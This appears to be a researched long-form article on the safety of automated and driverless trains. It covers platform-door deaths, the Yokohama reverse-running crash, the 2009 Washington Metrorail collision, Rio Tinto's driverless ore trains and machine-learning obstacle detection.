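A driver might see someone behaving strangely on the platform and slow down early, which a sensor on the track cannot do. But the sensor reacts faster and works round a bend. The train needs the same distance to stop in either case. On 3 October 2026, a man fell onto the track at Lionel-Groulx station on Montreal's conventional metro and couldn't climb back up before a train hit and killed him, according to The Canadian Press' *Montreal transit agency investigating death of man who fell onto subway tracks* (2026).

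Technical Safety BC reports that an international benchmarking group ranked SkyTrain seventh out of 19 metros. The comparison covered service and security as well as contact between people and trains, so it cannot isolate the effect of having no driver, but it gives no sign that SkyTrain is unusually dangerous. Metros with drivers face the same choice of safeguards. Toronto's transit operator, the TTC, has been comparing platform doors with sensors, cameras and simple guardrails.

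### The gap between two closed doors

Platform doors also create the hazard that Paris faced on its curved platforms. A person can be trapped between the train and the platform doors while both sets of doors are locked, as the interlock requires.

On 19 October 2016 a 36-year-old man died this way at Gimpo International Airport station in Seoul, on a line whose trains have drivers. A departing train dragged him after he became trapped between it and the platform door, according to METRO Magazine's *Man dies after being trapped by subway doors* (2016).

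Another passenger died in the same kind of gap on 6 May 2025, at Campo Limpo station in São Paulo, where no sensor monitored it. The station is on Line 5, not the city's driverless Line 4, so the death is better evidence about platform doors than about running without drivers. With or without drivers, a railway has to make the gap too small for a person, detect anyone trapped in it, or, as Paris did, give them a way to unlock the doors.

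In China, the designers of Guangzhou's metro and several metro operators have been working on a standard for detectors that find objects in the gap between platform screen doors and train doors. The explanatory notes to the draft, *城市轨道交通站台屏蔽门与列车门间隙异物智能探测系统技术规范（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), come from the China Communications and Transportation Association. A detector in the gap will have the same weakness as Vancouver's pressure plates if it reacts to bags and coat sleeves. It also has to work at every door of every train that stops.

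Mao, Wang and colleagues (2022), engineers at a Chinese train manufacturer, report in *全自动运行地铁线路的列车车门防挤压功能误触发故障及应对策略* that the function that stops train doors from crushing people often triggers falsely on fully automatic lines, seriously disrupting service.

### Why staff can override a door

A line has so many platform doors that one will often be out of order. Paris Line 1 has 954, so even if each failed only once in five years, a door would fail about every other day. Without a way to bypass the interlock, each failure could hold a train, and every train behind it, until a technician arrived.

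Railways therefore commonly give staff a switch beside each platform door, often called a local control box (LCB). When the switch is in its normal position, the platform door opens and closes with the train's doors. Staff can also operate the door manually or isolate it. Isolating a door removes it from the circuit that confirms all the doors are closed, so the train can leave as long as the others are shut.

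Staff can safely isolate a door if they have first closed and locked it and checked that nobody is in the way. Their check then replaces the automatic one. If they isolate the door before a trapped person is free, the train may receive permission to leave while they are still helping. Staff should therefore stop the train with the emergency button before doing anything else.

China's Ministry of Transport treats door isolation as an ordinary part of running a driverless line. Its trial rules, *城市轨道交通全自动运行系统运营技术和管理规范（试行）*, define a function that links an isolated train door to the platform door opposite it. The British principles are stricter and bar even controllers from overriding the door interlock.

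### Qi'an Road, 22 January 2022

At about 4:30 pm on Saturday 22 January 2022, a platform door caught an elderly woman as she was getting off a train at Qi'an Road station on Shanghai's Line 15. Staff went to help her, and she died after hospital treatment. This is the operator's account, reported in Global Times' *Shanghai metro passenger dies after being caught in platform screen door* (2022). The operator announced her death the following Tuesday and said the cause was under investigation. It also told passengers not to force their way on or off while doors were closing, according to Zhou's *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro* (2022).

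Neither report says that the train moved, a detail that appears only in weaker sources. Neuvition's *How to Prevent the Subway Platform Screen Door Accidents?* (2022), by a company that sells sensors for this purpose, says that the train started while staff were trying to free the woman and that she fell into the tunnel. According to a more specific account, staff had isolated the door from the interlock, which let the train leave. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to a manual override through "LCB settings" and a late emergency stop. The entry is machine-generated and is not independent confirmation.

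The account is plausible, because isolating the door would explain how the train could leave with staff standing beside it, but other explanations are possible. If the woman was in the gap and both sets of doors had closed around her, the interlock would have allowed the train to leave without anyone touching a switch.

The equipment could also have failed. In Boston on 10 April 2022, a Red Line train dragged and killed a passenger after its doors closed on his upper body, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Fatality Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority*. The train had an interlock that should have cut its power while a door was blocked. The Dorchester Reporter's *Short circuit cited in ’22 Red Line fatality when door trapped rider* reports that investigators found a short circuit had kept it from working. The Red Line is a conventional metro with an operator on the train.

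Investigators could use the door records and the station's cameras to distinguish between these explanations. No official report on the Shanghai death appears to have been made public, so the claim that staff isolated the platform door remains unconfirmed. There is also no published official finding on whether the door was open or closed when the train left, why anyone might have isolated it, or when someone pressed an emergency stop. It is unclear what the controllers could see and whether they could have stopped the train themselves.

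Chinese authorities have published detailed reports on other metro accidents. *北京地铁昌平线“12·14”列车追尾事故调查报告* (2024), by a Beijing government team, covers a collision between two trains and has sections on the signalling, the staff and the direct cause. *绍兴市“9·13”轨道交通2号线列车撞击事故调查报告* (2025), published by Zhejiang province, covers an accident in Shaoxing involving a train and cleaning staff.

The OECD entry also describes Line 15 as a fully automated "AI-based system" and attributes the death to a malfunction or operational error in AI-controlled safety mechanisms. The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the OECD's official views. Nothing in the operator's reported statements supports this description. Global Times mentions satellite navigation among the line's innovations, but not AI. The Ministry of Transport defines fully automatic operation as the linked control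 of signalling, trains, communications, platform doors and supervision, and this does not require AI. Even by the entry's account, the train left because people had overridden a safety control, and they then stopped it too late.

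## Yokohama 2019 and Washington 2009: when the control system itself failed

The Yokohama and Washington railways had both fenced off their tracks, but their own equipment created the danger. On 1 June 2019, an unattended train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left its terminus backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the line. Nobody was on the track and nobody had switched anything off, whereas staff had taken a safeguard out of use before the Shanghai death, if the unconfirmed account of it is right. In 2009, on Washington's Red Line, a train under automatic driving ran into a standing train while the protection system was authorising it to travel at 55 mph (89 km/h).

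### Eight seconds at Shin-Sugita

The Seaside Line runs for 10.8 km along Yokohama's waterfront, with rubber-tyred trains and gates at every platform. It opened in 1989 with drivers, introduced automatic driving with crew on board in 1992, and has run unattended trains since 1994. The train in the accident, a five-car set of the newer 2000 series, had been in service since 4:52 that morning without a recorded fault.

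The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) gives the sequence of events from the data recorders. At 20:14:40, with the train standing at its terminus, the station equipment commanded it to change direction from inbound to outbound. A second later the train's equipment reported that it had done so. The command to depart followed at 20:14:55. Two seconds later the train began to move towards the buffer 24.5 m behind it, which it hit at 25 km/h at 20:15:05.

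The buffer's designers had planned for impacts of up to 10 km/h. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the train hit it with about six times the energy they had allowed for. The train stopped in less than a second, with a peak deceleration of just over 1 g. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese accident reporting means more than 30 days of treatment.

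The motors kept driving the train for a moment after the impact. The investigators think the emergency brakes came on only because the shock jolted open a side door in the third car. Controllers saw an emergency brake indication, and a passenger told them over the intercom that the train had gone the wrong way.

### How the wire broke

Two wires running the length of the train carried the direction command to the motor controllers. One, called F, was live for outbound travel and the other, R, for inbound. The controllers responded to them as follows:

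| F wire | R wire | Direction in which the controllers drove the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Outbound |
| Dead | Live | Inbound |
| Live | Live | None: the train protection operated |
| Dead | Dead | The same direction as before |

In normal running one of the wires was always live, so the last row should never have applied. It did apply because of the edge of a stainless steel plate, 1.5 mm thick, in an equipment compartment in the first car. A bundle of 107 wires and cables, including F, rested on the plate. The manufacturer had cut the plate by laser, which left a square edge, and had not fitted a protector. The bundle hid the edge from the workers who laid the wires. F was a lightweight wire with insulation 0.4 mm thick, chosen because the line's structures and rubber tyres limit the weight of its trains.

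The train's vibration wore through the insulation over six years and 522,000 km. The operator's last monthly inspection, 11 days before the accident, had found the wiring in good order, but inspectors could not see this part without taking the train apart. On the outbound trip that left Shin-Sugita at 19:15, the bare wire touched the steel, arced and broke.

The circuit breaker could have stopped the train at that point. When the investigators recreated the fault, the surge lasted 0.27 seconds. They estimate about 65 A flowed through the breaker on the accident train, more than four times its rating of 15 A but too briefly to trip it. The rating was that high because the breaker also supplied the motor controllers. A separate 5 A breaker for the direction wires would very likely have tripped, because the surge would have been 13 times its rating. The train would then have made an emergency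 stop, and the Japan Transport Safety Board thinks the accident would probably not have happened.

Instead, the train carried on normally. Both wires were now dead, so the controllers kept the last direction they had received, which was outbound and therefore correct. At the far terminus R became live as usual, and the train ran back to Shin-Sugita. When the station equipment then signalled it to go outbound again, R went dead and the broken F stayed dead, so the controllers kept the motors set to inbound.

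Under the closed-circuit principle, a broken wire should stop the train, but this one left an old command in force. That command happened to be right for the rest of the first trip, so the fault stayed hidden until the train next needed F to change direction. The event recorder logged the moment F went dead, but nothing on the train was designed to act on it.

### Why nothing stopped the train

Before letting the train depart, the station equipment compared the direction it had ordered with the direction the train reported. The two matched because the train's report came from a separate pair of wires, not from F and R. These wires selected the driving desk at one end of the train or the other, and they were intact and had switched correctly to outbound.

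The designers originally intended to report the state of F and R. But when an automatic train stops slightly past its mark, it routinely backs up a little, and F and R briefly show the reverse of the direction the station has ordered. This would have produced a false error message. The designers used the desk wires instead, as the line's older trains did, because those don't change during the manoeuvre. This prevented the false errors, but the station could no longer detect a real one.

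The train also had a function to detect backward running, which its manufacturer had designed for trains that roll back slightly when starting uphill. The function applied the emergency brakes if the wheels turned against the commanded direction at between 3 and 20 km/h for more than a second. It took the commanded direction from the F or R wire. Both wires were dead, so it had no commanded direction to compare with the wheels' rotation and never operated.

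The last safeguard was overrun protection at the end of the track, which would have stopped an arriving train that entered the final section too fast. But the train received its speed signals through the antenna at the end meant to lead, and the equipment had correctly switched to the outbound end, further from the buffer. That antenna was still receiving permission to run at 40 km/h when the other end of the train struck the buffer. The antenna entered the final section after the train had moved another 86 mm.

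Six other Japanese operators were running unattended trains at the time. All of them compared several sources, including the direction registered by the motor controllers, and did not let a train move if the sources disagreed.

### Why the older trains would have stayed still

The line's original trains, the 1000 series, also used separate wires for the direction and the command to apply power. But their motor controllers had no memory and could not drive the motors without a direction, so a broken direction wire would have left the train standing in the station.

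Ordinary Japanese trains were safe for a different reason. Some had controllers with a memory, as the 2000 series did, but their circuits generally passed on the power command only if a direction command was present. The controller's manufacturer assumed that any train using its product would have such a circuit.

The 2000 series combined the separate wires of the older Seaside trains with the controller used on ordinary trains. Each had a good record but relied on a safeguard that the new train lacked. The memory was unnecessary because a relay already kept the direction wire live for the whole trip. In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) conclude that the fundamental cause was a motor control system based on the design of trains with drivers. Both had worked at the Japan Transport Safety Board, so their paper is not an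 independent second opinion.

The kind of mathematical proof used for Paris Line 14's software would not necessarily have helped. The controller kept the previous direction when both wires were dead, as its specification required. The specification didn't define what should happen if a command to apply power then arrived.

### Sixty-three meetings

The designers had many opportunities to notice this. Between December 2008 and June 2010 the operator and the train builder held 32 design review meetings, and by July 2010 they had held another 31 with the equipment makers. They discussed broken command wires in some of the control circuits, but not in the circuit that set the train's direction. The builder's design examination recorded "no finding" under safety and the environment.

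The companies disagreed about who had been in charge. The operator, which had few engineers and was replacing its trains for the first time, believed its contract made the builder responsible for the whole vehicle, including the equipment on board. The builder had never designed a train for this kind of line. It saw its job as designing the body and fitting the equipment together, and held the equipment makers responsible for the safety of their devices. Each company thought the other had been leading the review meetings.

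The builder also said it could not have understood every function of the automatic driving system. Equipment makers had withheld some information about devices such as the controllers as trade secrets, which the builder said was becoming more common as the electronics advanced. The builder received the specifications for the controller and the backward-running detector near the end of the design work, and nobody pointed out their unusual features.

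These gaps could lead to misunderstandings, as happened with the detector. According to the builder, participants in the meetings had considered that a train might move in a direction nobody had ordered, and had relied on the detector as a backup. The builder regarded it as an important part of train protection, while its manufacturer regarded it as a subsidiary function outside train protection. More meetings might not have exposed this misunderstanding unless somebody had asked what the detector did when the direction wire was broken.

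Engineers have to ask such questions when they use a systematic method. In failure mode and effects analysis, they consider each way each component could fail and work out the consequences for the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident, such as a train leaving backwards, and works back to every combination of faults that could cause it. Japan played a leading part in the hazard analysis for IEC 62267, but the Japan Transport Safety Board found that builders had seldom applied these methods to trains for Japanese operators and had relied on experience with earlier designs.

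Past experience did little to prepare designers for this failure. No unattended train had run backwards before, although one in Osaka had failed to stop at a terminus in 1993. On a train with a crew, designers could also expect someone on board to notice if it set off the wrong way, whereas an unattended train has to detect this automatically.

The operator changed the controllers so that they drive the motors only when exactly one of the two wires is live. The train now reports the state of F and R to the station, and the emergency brakes come on if the train moves while both wires are dead. The operator also removed the relay used for backing up to the mark. A hazard analysis of the automatic driving system found no further safety problems.

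The Board recommended that the transport ministry instruct operators and manufacturers to decide, before design begins, who is responsible for integrating the whole system, and to compare what each company regards as standard behaviour for its devices. This addresses the cause better than a rule about wire protectors would, because the next hidden fault will probably be in another component.

### A signal that never passed through the rails

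The Washington accident began with a track circuit. In Metrorail's track circuits, a transmitter sends a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. The receiver keeps a relay energized, which marks the section as vacant, until a train's wheels divert the signal.

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how one of these circuits near Fort Totten station failed. The transmitter's power transistors produced bursts of unwanted high-frequency oscillation, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver's electronics, bypassing the track. The bursts occurred only when the real signal reached a certain strength, so they had the same rhythm as the real code. The receiver accepted them as the signal from the rails and held the relay up, even with a train standing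 on the section.

A repair had made the bursts strong enough to do this. On the night of 16–17 June 2009, a crew replaced the part that feeds the transmitter's signal into the rails, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the relay pick up. Both settings were within the normal range. When investigators later tested the equipment, it failed to detect trains at 55% power but detected them at 30% and 60%.

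For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train. The system sent speed commands only to sections that it registered as occupied, and a train that received no command had to stop. Each undetected train therefore lost its speed command and began to slow down, but coasted into the next section, where the system detected it and sent a new command.

On the afternoon of 22 June, a train entered the faulty section at about 25 mph (40 km/h), although it was allowed 45 mph. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules, and was going slowly because of another train ahead. When the speed command disappeared, the train didn't have enough momentum to reach the next section and stopped entirely within the faulty one, which was 225 m long. The rule that a train must stop when it has no speed command is meant to be fail-safe, but here it left the train where the system could not detect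 it.

The next train was driving itself, with an operator in the cab. It had stopped automatically, and the operator had told passengers there was a train ahead. At 4:57:20 pm its speed command rose from 0 to 55 mph and it began to accelerate. Less than a minute later it struck the standing train at about 49 mph (79 km/h). Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The impact destroyed 19 m of the passenger space in the leading car, which was about 23 m long. The NTSB had recommended in 2006 that the railway strengthen these older cars or retire them sooner.

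### Four years of warnings

Metrorail had already come close to such a collision twice in one evening. On 7 June 2005, a circuit between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind received permission to keep going. Its operator saw the train ahead and braked, stopping about 15 m short of it. A little later the same thing happened to the next train, whose operator stopped about 6 m short.

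The railway's engineers found that the circuit could detect trains at its ends but not in the middle, and they never established why. They replaced all of its components and kept the old ones, but examined them with an instrument that could not register frequencies high enough to show the oscillation. Investigators found the oscillation when they tested the same components in 2009. Old data showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

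The engineers did not know the cause, but they developed two measures that could have prevented the 2009 accident. The first was a test procedure that required technicians to connect the rails in the middle of a circuit as well as at the transmitter end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The second was a program that searched the records for trains that had vanished from a circuit too early. Maintenance staff were supposed to run it every month, but the railway could find no record that they had.

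The crew that replaced the part at Fort Totten noticed that the circuit kept switching between vacant and occupied with no train nearby. The crew leader said that they had tested it in three places and watched it detect the first train of the morning, but the recorded data show that it missed that train. The control centre opened a work order for the flickering circuit, but nobody had acted on it by the time of the accident. A supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains", when technicians should instead shut down a faulty circuit and deal with the consequences later.

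Controllers had little chance of picking out the fault. The system produced about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The railway classed them as minor, and the software deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded. False signals also created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week. To keep these off the screens, the software removed any train whose track circuits had all shown vacant for 30 seconds. A real train that the circuits had stopped detecting would also disappear, without an alarm.

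After the accident, the railway tested 1,482 circuits and found the dangerous type of oscillation in 82. In eight of those, it was strong enough to need correction.

Responsibility was as divided as in Yokohama. The manufacturer had provided no maintenance plan that would reveal false signals. The railway hadn't made its own improved test routine. The committee that oversaw the railway's safety for Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia could not compel it to do anything, and the federal transit agency had no power to regulate its safety directly. AFRO's *Metro crash explained finally* quotes NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "a classic example of an organizational accident".

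### A train that vanished and a command that remained

In both accidents, the control system acted on false information about its own trains. In Washington it registered an occupied section of track as vacant, and in Yokohama it registered the train as set to go outbound when its motors were set to go inbound. Fences and platform gates keep out people and objects that the system cannot track, but they could not correct these errors. A closed track is safe only if the system also has accurate information about where its trains are and which way they will move.

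Yokohama's controllers kept a command that should have lapsed, whereas Washington's protection system calculated speeds only from the current state of the track circuits, without using trains' previous positions. A train cannot leave a section without entering the next one, so the system could have detected that something was wrong if it had tracked this sequence, as Lille's VAL system, designed in the 1970s, did.

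Both systems also had a check that was less independent than it appeared. In Yokohama, the backward-running detector depended on the same wire as the controllers it was meant to check. In Washington, the control-room screens used the same track circuits as the protection system, so a train that a circuit failed to detect could also disappear from the screens.

### Whether a driver would have prevented them

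A driver in Yokohama would probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. The train would still have set off backwards, but a driver would have felt it at once. If the train accelerated steadily and could brake at 1.0 m/s², the brakes had to take effect within about five seconds to stop it short of the buffer. That is enough time for an alert driver, but not for one distracted by a timetable. Rewiring the direction report would have been more reliable than adding a driver, because it would have kept the train from moving.

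The Washington train had an operator in the cab, and she pressed the emergency brake. The track curved, so she could not see the whole stopped train until she was 143 m away. The NTSB calculated that the trains would have collided at about 24 mph if she had braked at that moment, and at 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later.

Part of the standing train was visible from about 360 m. The NTSB's figures imply that a train travelling at 55 mph needed roughly 180 m to stop, so an operator who became concerned on first seeing it would have had about seven seconds to decide whether to brake. But operators on a busy line often see the back of another train, and this one could have been moving. The system had just stopped her train and restarted it, as it regularly did when the train ahead moved off. The NTSB cites research showing that people are likely to miss failures in automatic systems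 that have been reliable.

At Rosslyn, however, two operators of automatically driven trains noticed the danger in time. Operators therefore prevented a collision on two of the three occasions described here when Metrorail's protection system sent one train towards another. Three cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that an operator at GoA2 can prevent a collision but may also fail to, depending on the view ahead and how quickly the operator stops trusting the automatic system. Under the British principle that a technical system should do at least as well as the person it replaces, an unattended Metrorail would have to detect such a failure itself.

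### Washington's return to automatic driving

After the collision, the railway ordered operators to drive every train manually until it could be sure of the train control system. Manually driven trains still relied on the same track circuits for their speed limits, so the order did not restore independent protection, though it kept operators in the habit of watching the track and controlling the brakes.

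Manual driving continued until December 2024, except for a period on the Red Line in the mid-2010s. Automatic driving then resumed on the Red Line, and the other lines followed in 2025. A month before it resumed on the Red Line, a Metrorail train had carried passengers with its automatic train protection (ATP) switched off. Operators remain in the cabs, but in 2026 the railway was planning to move to full automation.

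Removing the operators would also remove the people who prevented the collisions at Rosslyn. In 2009 the NTSB recommended that the railway analyse its track data in real time and generate an alert whenever the system stopped detecting a train. The railway began work on a version with fewer false alarms. With an operator in each cab, such an alert could go to a controller, who would radio the train. The Red Line train lost power in the collision 48 seconds after receiving the wrong command, so on an unattended line the alert would have to stop the trains directly.

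Replacing track circuits with communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their own positions by radio, would avoid the fault that occurred at Fort Totten, but it would not rule out an error like the one in Yokohama, where the train reported its own direction incorrectly. This kind of report is a useful check only if it comes from the parts that move the train, such as the motors or wheels.

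The NTSB addressed recommendations to six other US transit systems that used the same make of track circuit equipment, including the one in Los Angeles. Los Angeles is now planning a driverless underground line through the Sepulveda Pass, between the San Fernando Valley and the city's Westside. The line has no older equipment to accommodate, so its designers can choose the trains, signalling and platforms together. They will still have to combine products from several companies, each with its own idea of what is standard. Under the Japanese recommendation, they would decide who is responsible for the combination before anyone begins to design it.

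## Ore trains, main lines and robotaxis: automation without a closed track

The Los Angeles line will run underground, so its designers can mostly ignore cars, livestock and fallen trees. Most railways cross roads and run past open fields, so a driverless train on them has to cope with obstacles on the track.

Driverless ore trains in Western Australia work much like a metro, except that public roads cross their track. Main-line trains have far more contact with the outside world and travel much faster. Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves on public roads, without fixed routes.

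### Ore trains and their level crossings

The mining company Rio Tinto carries iron ore from 16 mines to four port terminals in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. A typical train has three locomotives and 240 wagons, is about 2.5 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes, according to *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues at Hitachi. Hitachi developed the driverless system, AutoHaul, with Rio Tinto. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. Australia's rail safety regulator accredited AutoHaul in May 2018, and Rio Tinto finished introducing it that December. By 2022 the trains had run more than 30 million km without drivers, according to *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety*, a presentation by the Rio Tinto signalling engineer Hughes (2022).

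The control system has the same two layers as a metro's, automatic train protection (ATP) and automatic train operation (ATO). The ATP is based on the European Train Control System. The railway has one owner and few neighbours, but Hughes counts 47 active level crossings on the driverless routes. These crossings are open to the public and have equipment to warn road users.

Train drivers never provided much protection at these crossings. A loaded train needs more than 700 m to stop, a distance it covers in 42 seconds at 60 km/h, and Hughes says drivers who try to prevent a collision rarely succeed. But a driver does notice the impact, which might otherwise go undetected because the crossings are remote and a train this heavy might hit a car without derailing.

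Rio Tinto therefore added lights and barriers to warn road users, and laser scanners to detect anything standing on the crossing. If something stays there too long, the system stops the approaching train. According to Railway Gazette, cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers can see the crossing. If the train hits something, an onboard collision detector stops it.

The lasers only have to detect whether a small, known area is clear, much as a track circuit does for a section of rail, without identifying any obstacle. This is far easier than monitoring hundreds of kilometres of open track, where Rio Tinto relies mainly on few people being nearby.

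In 2022 Hughes said that the laser scanners had had no "true success", because no real emergency had yet required them. They had, however, stopped a train about 55 m short of a truck that stayed on a crossing too long, and the system had automatically applied a train's emergency brakes when a vehicle drove around the barriers. The scanners have to handle wildlife, vegetation, dust, low sun and reflections from the crossing barriers. They can't prevent a collision if a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train arrives.

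### The collision of 13 May 2024

The accidents reported in the news were of other kinds. On 3 September 2022, the rear wagons of a driverless ore train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine, and the regulator investigated, according to Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident*. An empty driverless train derailed in February 2024. Three months later, a driverless train ran into the back of a stationary one and derailed 22 wagons, as Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports.

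The most detailed account is *‘A catastrophic failure of safety systems’* (2024) by the Mining and Energy Union (MEU), which represents the rail workers. The union says a loaded train had broken in two, leaving 222 wagons on the line. A relief locomotive was due to couple to their northern end. The protection system normally keeps locomotives away from a standing train, so controllers had an "on-site override" that allowed one to approach. The union believes they sent the override to the wrong train, a loaded driverless one coming from the south. It hit the wagons at about 12:23 am. Six workers were at the northern end, roughly 2 km from the impact.

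The override was meant for a train with a driver, who would have talked to the shunter on the ground and stopped short. A driver also had to respond to the override within 30 seconds, or the brakes would come on. According to the union, a supervisor had to approve the controller's work before the override went out. At about ten past midnight, a mayday call had warned of a possible collision. If both times are right, there were about 13 minutes in which someone might have stopped the train.

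This is one side's account. It differs from the regulator's first statement, quoted in Mining Magazine, that the recovery train had hit the train it was sent to help. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports that Rio Tinto suspended the override during the investigation but said that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe.

If the union is right, the accident had little to do with the railway being open. As in Yokohama, engineers had carried over a feature from trains with drivers to a driverless system. Lille's designers had ruled out this kind of accident in the 1970s by giving the control centre no command that could bypass the protection system.

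### What a driver can see at 160 km/h

A main-line train travelling at 160 km/h needs about 1.3 km to stop, assuming a reaction time of 2 seconds and a braking rate of 0.8 m/s², so a driverless train would have to recognise a person on the track from that far away to stop in time.

Human drivers can't do this either. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, collect earlier measurements of how far away drivers notice things:

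| Object | Typical distance at detection | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | German field tests |
| Adult-sized target, in good visibility | 323 m | Russian field tests |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m | German field tests |
| Person without a safety jacket, by day | 240 m | German field tests |
| Child-sized target, in good visibility | 186 m | Russian field tests |
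| Person or car at night | Under 60 m | German field tests |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | Japanese accident records |

On the same braking assumptions, a driver who sees someone 240 m ahead can stop in time from about 65 km/h. From 160 km/h, the train would still be going about 150 km/h when it reached the person. Accident records from one European region, which Tagiew and Balaji also cite, suggest that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only 12% in all conditions. Main lines have always depended mostly on people and vehicles staying out of the way.

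These limits matter for approval because EU rules let a railway justify a new system by comparing it with one already in use, and Tagiew and Balaji argue that the existing system can be a human driver. A machine that took over the driver's lookout would then only need to match the driver, even if that meant failing to stop for most obstacles at high speed.

The comparison works only if the two also have similar interfaces. Railway specialists generally accept that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to an eye, but a laser scanner is not, so a developer who uses one has to compare it with another system or use another form of argument. A laser scanner could therefore be harder to approve than a camera that shares a driver's weaknesses, even though the scanner works better in the dark.

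### 711 measurements of drivers

To build systems that match drivers, engineers need to know how well drivers perform. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, where Tagiew and Balaji work, funded experiments in two simulators with 43 qualified train drivers. Cubes 90 or 180 cm wide appeared on or beside a straight track when the train was about 800 m away. Some were the orange of German railway safety jackets and others were a duller brown. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube. The researchers recorded 711 reaction times and distances at speeds of 40, 100 and 160 km/h, under different train protection systems.

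The drivers knew that cubes would appear and typically passed one every few kilometres. On a real railway, a driver can work for months without meeting an obstacle and is probably slower to react. A standard based on these results would therefore compare the machine with unusually alert people, which errs on the side of safety. The cubes were also easier to see than a person in dark clothes beside a hedge, and none appeared on a curve.

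The published figures leave out how often drivers missed a cube. A regulator needs this number more than the average reaction time, because a machine that usually reacts in half a second but fails to detect one person in 50 may be worse than a slow driver. Tagiew and Balaji say researchers could derive the miss rate from the raw data or run further experiments.

Comparison with a human driver seems a sensible standard for obstacle detection, since it stops regulators from demanding something no railway has ever provided. But detecting obstacles is only part of a driver's job. Two of the railway workers Hunter and colleagues interviewed said that car drivers react to signals as they come, whereas a train driver must know in advance where the signals, crossings and station speed limits are. The interviewees also saw the driver, signaller and guard as parts of one system that constantly exchanged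 information.

Hunter and colleagues give the example of the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a passenger train hit debris on the track. They think it would have been impractical to detect the debris early enough from the train. Proper drainage could have kept it off the line, whether or not the train was automated.

One union safety officer said that if people can't take the train they will take the car, which is more dangerous. The officer was talking about keeping lines open, but the same reasoning applies to automation, where a standard so strict that it reduced train services could lead to more road deaths.

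### Teaching a machine to recognise people

On Paris Line 14, engineers could state exactly when a train had to brake, because the train and the forbidden zone were both represented as ranges of numbers. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a person, because people stand, crouch, lie across the rails, carry umbrellas and wear almost anything.

Developers therefore use machine learning. They show a program thousands of pictures in which someone has drawn a box around every person, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its boxes match the hand-drawn ones. It can then draw boxes on a new picture and give each one a confidence score. Engineers choose the score at which the train should brake. A lower threshold results in fewer missed people but more false alarms.

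A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 900,000 in ten hours, so even one false alarm per million pictures would stop the train almost every day. Engineers can make the train brake only after the system detects a person in several pictures in a row, but a bush that looks like a person in one picture will probably look like one in the next. Emergency stops can also injure passengers, as experience in Vancouver showed.

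Pictures for training programs to detect people on the track are scarce because it is dangerous to put people in front of trains. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 12,205 pictures, recorded in one day at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany, with 33,556 boxes marking people. The actors included children, elderly people and people with difficulty walking, with and without safety jackets. One lay on the track, and another wore a kangaroo costume. The team left the faces unblurred because a program might otherwise learn to detect the blurring instead of the people.

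For safety, the train always moved away from the actors, so the pictures don't show the view from a train approaching someone. None were taken at night. The camera had 1,920 pixels across a field of view of almost 86 degrees, so an adult 1.3 km away would be less than two pixels tall. A longer lens would help, but it would capture less of the area beside the track.

The set also contains fewer independent encounters with people than its 33,556 boxes, because the boxes come from only 61 video sequences and most show the same people a fraction of a second later. Engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Tagiew and colleagues present the recordings as a basis for others to extend and say that more such sets are needed.

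*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports a test by University of York researchers in which a detector trained on an earlier German set of railway images failed to find green signals in pictures taken from 400 m away. This was a quick check with training data not meant for distant signals, so it is weak evidence of what a purpose-built detector could do. The York group argues that developers should automate one route at a time, as drivers learn them, instead of looking for a detector that works everywhere. This would restore some of the predictability of a metro, but people and animals could still appear anywhere on the route.

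### Two detectors and a safety case

The European railway software standards suit programs that engineers write from a specification and check against it. A trained neural network has no such specification, and engineers cannot tell which people it will fail to detect by inspecting its parameters. The York paper cites Peleska and colleagues as finding that these standards offer no concrete way to approve machine learning in train control.

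Peleska and colleagues proposed using UL 4600, an American standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including the parts based on machine learning. They designed a control system for a driverless train and assessed it against the standard. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) develops this design for freight trains and explains how it detects obstacles through several channels that should fail independently.

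Adding a second detector can greatly reduce the number of missed obstacles. If each detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But suppose a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both, such as thick fog or training pictures that never showed anyone lying down. Both then miss about one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The safety case therefore depends on showing that the detectors fail independently, which is hard to establish for causes nobody has thought of. Using different kinds of sensor helps with fog and darkness, but it helps less if developers train both detectors on the same scenes.

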